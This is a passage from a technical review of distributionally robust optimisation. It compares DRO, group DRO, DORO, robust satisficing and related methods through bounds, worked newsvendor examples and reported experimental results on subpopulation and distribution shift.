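$$\Pr\big(Q\notin\mathcal P\big)\ \le\ \nu+\frac{c}{\gamma\sqrt M}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2M}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Whenever the set contains $Q$, the worst-case loss bounds the deployment loss of every decision, by the containment theorem. The probability now includes the draw of the new environment.

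The bound depends on the number of environments, not the number of observations in each. With 20 environments, $\nu=0.05$ and 95 per cent confidence, the first and last terms already add up to 0.32. Reducing the last term to 0.05 takes about 600 environments. A chain with hundreds of shops might have that many, but most users do not.

Other ways of combining environments rest on different assumptions. Pooling all the data and applying ERM assumes that the new environment resembles the average of the old ones. Using the convex hull, the set of all mixtures of the observed distributions, assumes that $Q$ is such a mixture. If one branch of the bakery sells 10 loaves every day and another sells 20, a branch that sells 15 every day is not a mixture of the two. The kernel ball around the two branches contains it if the kernel is Gaussian with a width of at least about 4.5 loaves. Intersecting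 Wasserstein balls around the observed distributions requires a limit on the distance from $Q$ to each of them.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches on a newsvendor problem with two products. They drew the training environments and 100 test environments from the same population, so their main assumption held by construction. The table gives the average costs for three of the methods; negative costs are profits.

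| Environments | Observations in each | Pooled data | Convex hull | Kernel ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30–100 | 42.37 | 35.00 | 35.26 |
| 2 | 200–500 | 39.93 | 14.04 | 7.53 |
| 20 | 30–100 | 19.68 | −4.92 | −18.35 |
| 20 | 200–500 | 8.25 | −18.04 | −20.66 |

A 1-Wasserstein ball around the pooled data gave exactly the same costs as the pooled data alone, as expected for this loss. The kernel ball did well with only two environments, far fewer than its theorem would need for a meaningful guarantee. The kernel ball's result is evidence that the set's shape suits the problem, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

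The researchers also used sales of five coffee products from a chain in New York. They treated each product in turn as new and planned its stock using sales of the other four. The kernel ball had the lowest cost for four of the five products, 1 to 5 per cent below the cost of pooling. With four environments, the last term of the bound is 0.61 at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers gave each method the settings that produced its best overall results, but a shop with no sales of the new product could not have identified those settings.

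Instead of requiring a known radius, the method assumes that the new environment comes from the same population as the old ones. This is plausible for a new branch in a similar neighbourhood, but doubtful when a company enters a new country or conditions drift over time, because the new environment then differs systematically from the earlier ones. The method also assumes that the observed environments are independent. In a test on nine sets of exchange-traded funds, the kernel ball gave the best ratio of return to risk for seven. However, six of the nine sets covered the same three sectors of the US market over the same months, so the test provides less evidence about an unfamiliar market than nine independent environments would.

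## What experiments show about robust training

Experiments on robust training rarely measure whether the ambiguity set contains the test distribution. But under subpopulation shift, where the same groups appear in training and deployment in different proportions, readers can work this out from the group sizes in the data. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

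### When a group lies inside the set

If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, restricting the population to that group multiplies each member's probability by $1/s$ and sets everyone else's to zero.

The uncertainty set in conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) DRO with parameter $\alpha$ contains every distribution that raises no probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. It therefore contains the distribution of a group that makes up a share $s$ of the population exactly when $\alpha\le s$. The worst-case loss is the average loss on the hardest share $\alpha$ of the data. The group's χ²-divergence from the population is $1/s-1$, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence is $\log(1/s)$. To contain a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, a χ²-ball needs a radius of 99 and a Kullback-Leibler ball a radius of 4.6.

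These calculations apply to a set centered on the data-generating distribution. With continuous data, a φ-divergence ball around the sample can contain the empirical distribution of the group's training examples but cannot contain the group's full distribution.

### A contained group can still be ignored

In 2018 Weihua Hu, Gang Niu, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama proved that DRO with a φ-divergence ball can return the same classifier as ERM. Their result concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Under this loss, the worst distribution simply moves probability from correct answers to errors, and how much it can move depends only on the overall error rate $e$. The worst-case error is

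$$\text{CVaR: }\ \min(1,\,e/\alpha),\qquad\qquad \chi^2\text{-ball: }\ \min\big(1,\ e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}\big).$$

Until they reach 1, both expressions rise with $e$, so the classifier with the fewest errors on average also has the lowest worst-case error.

For example, take a population with a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority, and set $\alpha=0.1$, so that the CVaR set contains the minority's distribution:

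| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | CVaR worst case | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 6% | 6% | 6% | 60% | 6% |

ERM and CVaR DRO both select A, which is wrong on half of the minority group. The worst-case figures for A and B are both correct upper bounds, but the bound for B is ten times its error on either group. B's bound is this loose because it covers a population made up mostly of people B gets wrong, drawn from both groups, and neither group has that makeup.

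Group DRO uses a smaller set that contains only mixtures of the known groups, so the worst case is the worst group, and DRO picks B. Hu and co-authors also recommended adding such structure to the set. In practice, classifiers train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors more. DRO and ERM can therefore differ, although evaluation usually still counts errors.

Knowing the groups is not enough to ensure good worst-group accuracy if the model can memorise its training data. Shiori Sagawa and co-authors (2020) found that group DRO needed strong regularisation to improve worst-group accuracy in large neural networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so it minimises both the average and the worst-group loss. Achieving a low training loss under either objective then doesn't ensure accuracy on new examples from a small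 group. A strong penalty on the weights, or early stopping, prevents the perfect fit, so the choice of objective affects the result.

### Large gains on tabular data

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) compared robust and ordinary methods on five datasets covering income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. They also predicted income in one US state with a model trained on another. They formed four evaluation groups by pairing an attribute, such as sex, with the label.

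The paper's own method adapts a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that reads a labelled table and predicts labels for new rows. It splits each class into clusters of similar rows and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It updates only 8,320 of TabPFN's parameters, about 0.016 per cent.

| Method | True groups used in training | Mean group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, new state |
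|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | no | 72.1 | 44.7 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | no | 72.9 | 46.0 | 64.3 |
| CatBoost (tree ensemble) | no | 72.8 | 46.0 | 64.1 |
| CVaR DRO | no | 69.1 | 45.6 | 60.9 |
| χ² DRO | no | 70.0 | 47.8 | 60.9 |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | no | 69.0 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| TabPFN, not adapted | no | 73.8 | 47.9 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, group DRO on clusters | no | 79.3 | 72.6 | 68.3 |
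| Neural network, group DRO | yes | 76.5 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| TabPFN, group DRO | yes | 79.3 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| TabICL, balanced examples | yes | 80.1 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Kim and colleagues took the figures for the CVaR, χ² and Kullback-Leibler methods from an earlier study instead of rerunning them. None of the three beat the ERM network's worst-group accuracy by more than about three points on the five datasets, and all three fell below it in a new state. Nobody measured whether these methods' uncertainty sets contained the test groups. The set of mixtures of the true groups contains every test group on the five datasets, up to sampling error, if the training and test rows come from the same population. With that set, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 25 points.

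The DRO objective accounts for much of the gain on clusters. Training the same 8,320 parameters on the average loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for DRO. Retraining the whole model gave 48.0 per cent with the average loss and 69.0 per cent with DRO. The comparison is imperfect because the DRO runs also used the worst cluster's validation accuracy to decide which version of the model to keep.

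A worst-case objective may not be necessary, though. The last row of the table comes from TabICL, another tabular foundation model, which received equal numbers of examples from each group. It did about as well as group DRO without an adversary or an ambiguity set. Giving the two classes equal weight in TabPFN's training loss, without regard to groups, raised its worst-group accuracy only to 48.4 per cent. The methods that produced these gains all give small groups more influence on the prediction.

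A simulation shows how that happens inside the adapted model. Two majority groups each made up 45 per cent of the training data and two minority groups 5 per cent each, while all four had equal shares of the test data. TabPFN's prediction for a new row is a weighted vote of the labelled rows. For a typical minority row, the share of the weight that came from its own group rose from 23 per cent before adaptation to 56 per cent after. For a typical majority row, it fell from 97 to 64 per cent.

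Making losses more equal across groups limits how much a shift in group shares can raise the average loss. This follows from a version of the shortfall inequality's total variation bound that Kim and colleagues prove for group shares, in which the gap between the highest and lowest group losses replaces the full range of the loss. In the simulation, the total variation distance between the training and test shares is 0.4. The shift can therefore raise the average error by up to 20 percentage points if group error rates range from 10 to 60 per cent, but by at most four points if they range from 20 to 30 per cent.

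In a second version of the method, the set combines mixtures of several predicted label distributions with a Wasserstein ball around the inputs. This version's worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 69.3 per cent. On the income data, raising the ball's radius from 0 to 1 changed accuracy on validation clusters by less than 0.1 points. A radius of 0 means there is no ball, so the ball had no measurable effect there.

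### Wrong groups and new states

Clusters don't always match the groups that matter. When Kim and colleagues trained and tested on data from Massachusetts, adapting TabPFN with clusters lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent, while adapting it with the true groups raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent. When they trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data, clusters lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent, and the true groups raised it to 76.4 per cent.

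The researchers repeated the test with four other tabular foundation models. In both settings, training with clusters lowered worst-group accuracy for all five models, while training with the true groups raised it. The researchers suggest that the clusters did not match the evaluation groups. Because each pair of runs used the same architecture and the same kind of objective, the results are strong evidence that the wrong groups can make robust training harmful.

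The transfers between states also test group DRO when the target population is outside the uncertainty set. For Michigan's population to be a mixture of the Massachusetts groups, high-earning women, for example, would need to have exactly the same distribution of ages, jobs and education in both states. That is very unlikely, though nobody measured how far outside the set Michigan lay. With the true groups, robust training still raised worst-group accuracy in all three transfers, so the set did not need to contain the target population for accuracy to improve.

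Reweighting groups can't represent every change between states. In their 2023 WhyShift study of natural shifts in tabular data, Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind. Reweighting groups defined by sex and income can represent a state where fewer women earn high incomes. But it multiplies a woman's odds of a high income by the same factor whatever her education, so it can't represent a state where a degree makes less difference to those odds.

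### Sets that are too large

Kim and colleagues also adapted TabPFN with χ²-balls of increasing size. Their parameter $\alpha$ sets the radius, and the formula above gives the smallest group that a ball of that radius contains.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest group contained | Worst-group accuracy, five datasets | Worst-group accuracy, income by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | whole population | 47.3 | 65.3 |
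| 0.6 | 53% | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 37.8 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 37.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 37.1 | 60.1 |

The largest set contains every group that makes up at least 0.6 per cent of the data, so its worst-case loss is a valid bound for far more groups than the smallest set's. Yet training with the largest set gave worst-group accuracy about ten points lower on the five datasets than training on the ordinary average loss. Kim and colleagues conclude that emphasising examples with high losses may not be enough to help the worst group.

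The cross-entropy loss may explain this. If two people have identical features but different labels, no prediction can have a loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, on both of them. Predicting 50 per cent gives that loss for either label. The more weight the worst-case distribution can put on such cases, the more DRO favours predictions near 50 per cent, which limit the loss for either label but are useless for deciding between them.

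The number of clusters has a similar effect, because splitting groups more finely allows more mixtures. Going from two to eight clusters per class lowered the TabPFN method's worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 72.6 to 61.4 per cent. On income within single states, however, accuracy was 71.1 per cent with two clusters and 72.6 per cent with eight.

### Outliers and a set that missed the smallest group

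On photographs of faces, φ-divergence DRO beat ERM by a wide margin, with uncertainty sets too small to contain every group. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups. CVaR DRO did best at $\alpha=0.1$ and χ² DRO at $\alpha=0.3$. The CVaR set contains every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of the data, and the χ² set contains every group that makes up at least about 16 per cent. The smallest group made up about 0.8 per cent.

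Worst-group accuracy was 53.9 per cent for ERM, 66.4 for CVaR and 67.8 for χ². The uncertainty sets were not guaranteed to contain the smallest group's distribution, so putting more weight on hard images must have helped in some other way. But it also lowered average accuracy from 95 to about 83 per cent.

Zhai and colleagues blame outliers, such as mislabelled images, for the trouble with larger uncertainty sets. They conjecture that about 0.5 per cent of CelebA's training images are outliers. If so, outliers could make up more than 60 per cent of the worst case at $\alpha=0.008$, which consists of the hardest 0.8 per cent of images. This $\alpha$ is small enough for the uncertainty set to include the smallest group. At $\alpha=0.1$, the worst case consists of the hardest 10 per cent of images, and outliers could make up at most 5 per cent of those.

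They tested the explanation on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. On the original data, DRO had lower accuracy than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They then cleaned the data by training a model with ERM and removing the 200 training examples with the highest loss, five times in all. On the remaining 4,049 of 5,049 examples, DRO was stable and accurate. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in the cleaned data, DRO became unstable and inaccurate again, while ERM barely changed.

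Removing examples with high losses also removes people who are hard to predict for legitimate reasons, perhaps because they belong to a small group, so the first half of the test can't separate the effect of errors from that of hard cases. The second half flips labels, which changes only the errors, so it is better evidence that outliers can destabilise DRO.

Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch of training examples by loss, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.1$ and a batch of 1,000, CVaR-DORO drops the ten examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 99. The table gives worst-group accuracies, including for CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments.

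| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ² | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the matching DRO method in every comparison, though the χ² gain on CelebA was well within the margin of error. The filter can't distinguish a mislabelled image from a member of a small group, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ it could in principle discard the smallest CelebA group entirely. Worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell at higher values.

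Zhai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for contaminated data. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, the loss on every clean group is at most

$$\max\Big\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\ \ \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is DORO's worst-case loss on the contaminated data and $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss of every model. For CelebA, with $\alpha=0.008$, $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $\sigma=1$, the second term is about 27. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this guarantee does not explain the improvement.

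### Choosing which model to keep

On CelebA, a DRO model's worst-group accuracy depended heavily on when training stopped. Its standard deviation across the epochs of a single run was 21 points for CVaR and 9 for ERM. CVaR-DORO reduced the CVaR figure to 17 points.

Zhai and colleagues handled this by choosing the epoch, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with known groups. The reported results therefore depend on group labels, even though the training algorithm doesn't need them. They tried selecting models without such labels, for example by the lowest CVaR loss, but found none of the alternatives satisfactory. Part of DRO's advantage on CelebA may therefore come from using group labels to select the model, and the experiment doesn't show how large that part is. They chose ERM's epoch the same way, but its accuracy varied less, so it had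 less to gain.

Kim and colleagues chose models by their worst accuracy across the estimated clusters. On the five tabular datasets, the chosen models came within 1.1 points of models trained and selected with the true groups. In Massachusetts, training on the clusters lowered worst-group accuracy, and selection did not reveal this drop because it used the same clusters.

### The role of the optimiser

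Poor optimisation, another possible reason for DRO's disappointing results, doesn't fit the evidence on COMPAS. The DRO loss fell steadily on both training and test data while accuracy fluctuated, so a lower DRO loss didn't mean fewer errors.

Elsewhere the optimiser does seem to matter. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, point out that most general DRO methods update a network with plain gradient steps or related schemes. Modern networks usually train with adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter. Their optimiser, ALSO, combines Adam with changing weights on the training examples. In its simplest form, it looks for the weights $\pi$ that solve

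$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

The exact solution gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell(\theta,z_i)/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, an example with a loss of 2.1 would count 55 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet, so ALSO changes the example weights gradually.

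One experiment compared ALSO with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and with four other DRO methods on 14 tabular datasets, with 15 runs each. ALSO's average result was better than AdamW's on all 14 datasets and the best of any method on 11. The other four DRO methods beat AdamW on one, one, six and seven datasets. Most of ALSO's gains were small. On six of the eight datasets scored by prediction error, it cut AdamW's error by less than 0.5 per cent, and the largest cut was 2.3 per cent, on California house prices. Running AdamW with ALSO's settings did not reproduce the gains, so they don't come from better tuning.

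This supports the view that weak optimisers have held DRO back, although the methods also use different objectives. The experiment doesn't test whether the uncertainty set contains the test distribution, because ALSO has a penalty $\lambda$ instead of a fixed radius and nobody measured the distance to the test data. Some of the datasets have a shift between training and test, and others mainly have rare classes or extreme values. Since the scores are ordinary averages on test data, the gains are best credited to reweighting during training.

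In another experiment, Feoktistov and colleagues removed images from one of two classes until the other was up to 50 times as common, then tested on balanced data. At 50 to 1, a Kullback-Leibler ball would need a radius of 1.28 to contain the balanced distribution. ALSO, which uses no such radius, beat the alternatives, most clearly at ratios of 30 to 1 or higher.

### Gains from a Wasserstein ball that missed the test data

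Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, tested Wasserstein DRO with small neural networks. They simulated 1,000 training examples with ten inputs each and replaced each example, with probability $s$, by one from a shifted distribution. They varied $s$ from 0 to 0.25. One test set contained no shifted examples, and the other contained them at twice the training rate. They chose the radius by cross-validation from six values between 0 and 0.25.

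In every regression setting, DRO had a lower error than ERM. The difference was larger on the perturbed test sets, reaching around 10 per cent. DRO also outperformed ERM in every classification setting, but by less as $s$ grew. On handwritten digits with hidden patches, bright corners or noise, and with some labels swapped, DRO did better than ERM in nearly all cases.

The theory covers any test distribution within the chosen radius of the data-generating one. In the regression simulation, the training mixture lies halfway between the two test distributions, so its 1-Wasserstein distance to each is the same, namely $s$ times the distance between the standard and the shifted distribution. Those two are at least 0.66 apart, because the means of their inputs and response differ by that much in Euclidean distance. At $s=0.25$, any radius below 0.16 therefore excluded both test distributions,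 and cross-validation could not detect that the share of shifted examples would double.

The algorithm's ball is centred on the sample, and it did not contain the standard test distribution at any of the listed radii. Five of the inputs are continuous and five are binary. The largest radius was 0.25, and by the earlier volume argument, any distribution on 1,000 points is at least 0.30 from the standard distribution in Euclidean distance.

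DRO still did better, even at $s=0$, where there was no shift. That gain can only come from reducing the effect of sampling error, as regularisation does. The extra gain on perturbed data suggests that this regularisation also made the networks less sensitive to the shift. Containment does not explain either gain on the standard test set, and the experiment did not show that the uncertainty set contained the perturbed distribution.

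### The radius as an insurance premium

Companies that enter a new market have too little data there to tune the radius of the uncertainty set. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) use records of past actions and their results to learn policies that choose an action for each person, such as an offer or a medicine. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over a Kullback-Leibler ball around the environment the records came from. They report that in synthetic tests this method was robust in a way that standard policy learning was not.

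They suggest two ways to choose the radius. One is to estimate it from differences between places already observed, as they do with voter turnout across cities in Michigan's 2006 primary election. The other is to treat robustness as insurance. The user calculates the best worst-case value for a range of radii, decides how much expected profit to give up, and picks the largest radius that stays within that limit. If the environment doesn't change, the user loses no more than the chosen amount.

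The second method determines how much protection the user can accept, but it doesn't estimate how far the new market will be from the old one. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that a shift beyond the radius can reduce the value further. They argue that the old environment's optimal policy would then do much worse, but this isn't always true.

Suppose the ordinary policy earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, while the robust policy earns 4.8 in 99 per cent of cases and loses 5 in the rest. Their worst-case values are:

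| Kullback-Leibler radius | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.19 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.9 |

A user who trains at a radius of 0.19 picks the robust policy, which outperforms the ordinary policy well beyond that radius. But the robust policy loses money if the rare loss becomes common enough, while the ordinary policy can never earn less than zero.

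## Methods that limit the damage outside the set

DRO minimises the worst-case loss inside the ambiguity set and accounts for the loss outside it only indirectly. Several newer methods include the loss outside the set in their objective. The best known, robust satisficing, uses no ambiguity set. It lets the loss rise with distance from the training data and makes that rise as slow as possible. Other methods keep an ambiguity set but allow for errors in the model or data used to build it.

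### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the user for a tolerated loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. The method then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R_P(\theta)\ \le\ \tau+k\,W_1(P,\hat P_n)\quad\text{for every }P.$$

The constraint covers every distribution on the assumed range of the data. The training distribution is at distance zero, so the average training loss cannot exceed $\tau$, and $\tau$ must be at least the lowest training loss, which ERM achieves. Setting $\tau$ above that minimum lets the method look for a model with a lower rate $k$. Long, Sim and Zhou call the lowest rate the fragility of the problem.

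They argue that a tolerated loss is easier to specify than a radius. A baker may not know what a Wasserstein radius of 0.7 loaves means, but can say that a loss 10 per cent above the best achievable on past data would be acceptable.

If the deployment distribution $Q$ lies at distance $D$ from the sample, the expected loss under $Q$ is at most $\tau+kD$. This holds for any $D$, so the user need not assume that an uncertainty set contains $Q$. But $D$ is unknown, and the bound may be too weak to use. For example, if the loss never exceeds 1, then with $\tau=0.1$ and $k=2$ the bound is above that maximum whenever $D$ is greater than 0.45.

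When the data come from $P_0$ itself, Long, Sim and Zhou use the Fournier-Guillin theorem to obtain a confidence level. The probability that the true loss exceeds $\tau+kr$ is at most the probability that $P_0$ lies farther than $r$ from the sample. In high dimensions, the bound therefore again tightens slowly as the sample grows. With 10,000 uniform points in the ten-dimensional cube, $P_0$ is always at least 0.33 from the sample, so this argument can't give a bound below $\tau+0.33k$.

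Robust satisficing also requires models that differ in sensitivity. In the bakery with no cap on demand, the loss for every order eventually rises by one per extra customer, so $k$ can't be below 1. With $\tau=2$, every order from 9 to 12 loaves achieves $k=1$, so the method doesn't distinguish between them.

### How close it is to DRO

The dual form of the worst-case loss, in which $k$ is the price of transport, shows how the two methods are related. Define

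$$g(\theta,k)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\zeta}\big[\ell(\theta,\zeta)-k\,d(z_i,\zeta)\big].$$

DRO with a 1-Wasserstein ball minimises $kr+g(\theta,k)$ over $\theta$ and $k$. Robust satisficing minimises $k$ subject to $g(\theta,k)\le\tau$. Let $(\theta^*,k^*)$ be a DRO solution, and let $\tau^*=g(\theta^*,k^*)$. A model that met the target $\tau^*$ with a smaller $k$ would have a DRO objective below the minimum, which is impossible. The DRO model therefore solves the satisficing problem with target $\tau^*$. Li cites a proof that the two methods have the same family of solutions for convex problems.

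That makes some of the claims for robust satisficing harder to interpret. Long, Sim and Zhou found that it did better than robust optimisation on a variety of measures in simulations of portfolios and of stock in a network of stores. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites experiments on well-known supervised learning datasets in which it generally did better when cross-validation set both methods' parameters. If both methods solve a convex problem exactly and use the same distance, these gains must come from the choice of parameter or from how each method breaks ties. Many problems with later corrective decisions require approximations, and the solutions can then differ for other reasons.

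Long, Sim and Zhou give a stock-ordering example in which setting a target works better than setting the size of the uncertainty set. Ten branches each face a demand between 0 and 20 loaves, and the nominal demand is zero. A loaf costs 1 if ordered in advance and 2 in an emergency. Classical robust optimisation guards against every demand pattern with a total of at most $r$. For any $r$ up to 80, it orders nothing, because the demand could always occur at the branches with the least stock.

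Robust satisficing with a target of 50 puts five loaves in each branch. The rate is then 1.5 per loaf of demand, against 1.75 for ordering nothing. The total cost is 350 if demand is 20 loaves at every branch, compared with 400 for ordering nothing, but it is 50 instead of 8 if only four customers come.

Replacing the set of demand patterns with a Wasserstein ball of distributions doesn't help DRO much. If the lowest total expected demand in the ball is below 100, DRO still orders nothing, and if it is above 100, DRO fills every branch to capacity. At exactly 100, all equal orders tie, so the intermediate orders are DRO solutions at only one radius. A user of robust satisficing can reach them by gradually raising the target.

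A recent variant applies the same idea to single outcomes. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a conformal score to measure how far the outcome is from its forecast, and limits the realised cost to $\tau$ plus $k$ times that score. If held-out data show that the score stays below $q$ with 95 per cent probability, the cost stays below $\tau+kq$ with at least that probability.

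### A bound on the excess loss

Li sets the target at the lowest training loss plus a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Under the same assumptions as for the DRO bound under shift, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$R_Q(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{RS}})-J_Q\ \le\ k\,W_1(P_0,Q)+\varepsilon+\big[J_0-J_Q\big]+\frac{48\,(C+L\Delta)}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two data points. DRO reduces the distance that counts as shift, while robust satisficing leaves the distance alone and multiplies it by $k$ instead of $L$. The rate $k$ never exceeds $L$, since any model whose training loss meets the target satisfies the constraint with $k=L$. The price is $\varepsilon$.

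Li's sampling error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, which improves on an earlier bound for this method that shrank like $n^{-1/d}$ in high dimensions. But the constants are large. If $C$, $L$, $\Delta$ and $M$ are all 1 and $\eta=0.05$, the last two terms add up to 0.99 with 10,000 data points, almost the full range of the loss, and to 0.10 with a million.

In the earlier example with loss $|1-xz|$ and every training point at $z=1$, ERM and DRO both picked $x=1$. The training loss of $x$ is $1-x$, and its loss rises at a rate of at most $x$ as the data move. Robust satisficing with tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers $x$ until the training loss reaches the target, which gives $x=1-\varepsilon$ and a rate of $k=1-\varepsilon$. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.3$ and a DRO radius of 0.5, and sets every deployment point to $a$.

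| $a$ | Excess loss, ERM and DRO | Excess loss, satisficing | DRO bound | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.7 |

Robust satisficing has the lower loss when $a$ is negative or above about 1.18, and the higher loss in between. With no shift, its loss is 0.3 and that of the other methods is zero. Its bound is lower than the ERM bound only for shifts larger than 1, whatever the tolerance, because $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)D$ is below $D$ only when $D>1$. At $a=1.4$ the bounds rank the methods in the wrong order, since DRO has the lower bound but a loss 20 times as high.

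### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

To compare DRO and robust satisficing fairly, Li gives both the same partial information about the shift. Suppose first that the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. DRO uses the size as its radius $r$. Robust satisficing uses the worst-case loss of the ERM model over the same ball as its target. The penalties for robustness are then equal up to sampling error. The distance term is zero for DRO, because the ball around $P_0$ contains $Q$, but it is $kr$ for satisficing. DRO's bound is therefore smaller by about $kr$.

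In the example, if the shift has size 0.4, DRO keeps $x=1$ and loses 0.4 in either direction. Robust satisficing with a target of 0.4 picks $x=0.6$, which loses 0.16 if the data move up to 1.4 and 0.64 if they move down to 0.6. Its average loss over the two directions is also 0.4. DRO has the smaller worst-case loss, and a bound for an unknown direction can reflect only the worst case.

Suppose the user knows the direction of the shift and guesses its size, which picks out one distribution along the known path. DRO then uses the distance to that distribution as its radius, and satisficing uses the ERM model's loss on it as its target. Up to sampling error, the satisficing penalty is never larger than the DRO penalty, because it depends on the loss at that one distribution rather than the worst loss over the whole ball.

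If the true distance is $D$ and the guess gives a radius $r$ below it, the distance terms are $L(D-r)$ for DRO and $kD$ for satisficing. Satisficing has the smaller one when

$$\frac rD\ \le\ 1-\frac kL.$$

If $k$ is half of $L$, the guess must be at most half the true distance. A guess at least as large as the true distance makes the DRO term zero, and the overall comparison can then go either way. Li also finds an exception when the known direction is the worst one for the model. The DRO bound can then be lower even if the guess is somewhat too small.

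In the example, a user who expects the data to move up to 1.3 gets the tolerance of 0.3 in the table. If the data move to 3, satisficing loses 1.1 and DRO loses 2. But satisficing can lose more than DRO when the user overestimates the move. A user who expects 1.8 gets $x=0.2$, and if the data only reach 1.1, satisficing loses 0.78 and DRO loses 0.1.

### Two simulations

Li's newsvendor simulation, described earlier for DRO and ERM, also included robust satisficing. The two products each had an average demand of 50 units with a standard deviation of 2, and they shared a capacity of 105. When each method was given only the size of the shift, DRO had lower overall losses than satisficing at every size tested. Satisficing also did worse than ERM, and its losses rose quickly as the shift grew.

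In the second scenario, demand rose by 16 units in a known direction, and guesses of the increase ranged from a third of its true size to four times it. Li sampled 50 directions in which mainly the product with the higher shortage cost gained customers, and 50 in which mainly the other product did. In the first group, when the guess was far too low, both robust methods could beat ERM, and satisficing could beat DRO. DRO had the advantage when the guess was too high. In the second group, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew, and large guesses also hurt DRO.

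The targets help explain the deterioration. With exactly estimated averages, ERM has an expected loss of 5.5 under the training distribution. If only the product with the higher shortage cost gains customers, a correct guess sets the target at about 73, and a guess four times too high sets it at about 313. The higher target permits even giving that product the whole capacity and ordering none of the other, which would cost about 205 under the training distribution. Such trades are likely because ERM already uses 103 of the 105 units of capacity, so protecting one product means taking stock from the other.

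Li's test with ten stores also included satisficing. Average demand per store was 20 units, with a variance of 50. An emergency unit cost 30, and an advance unit cost 5, 10 or 20. The true shift had length 4, or about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly, and Li evaluated each plan on 1,000 demand patterns. When the guess of this length was far too low, satisficing had a lower average cost than DRO. When the guess was too high and advance units cost 5, DRO's excess stock made it much more expensive than both satisficing and ERM. When they cost 20, DRO responded cautiously to the high guess and was less expensive than satisficing.

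Satisficing raised its advance orders almost in proportion to the guess, much as it did in the ten-branch example. Its 95th-percentile cost was generally lower than DRO's at all three prices. The bounds don't predict this difference because they concern average losses.

### A price for leaving the set

A different approach keeps the ambiguity set and charges the worst-case distribution for leaving it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*, start from Scarf's set of all demand distributions with a given mean and variance, and allow for the possibility that those two numbers are wrong. For an order $q$, their objective is

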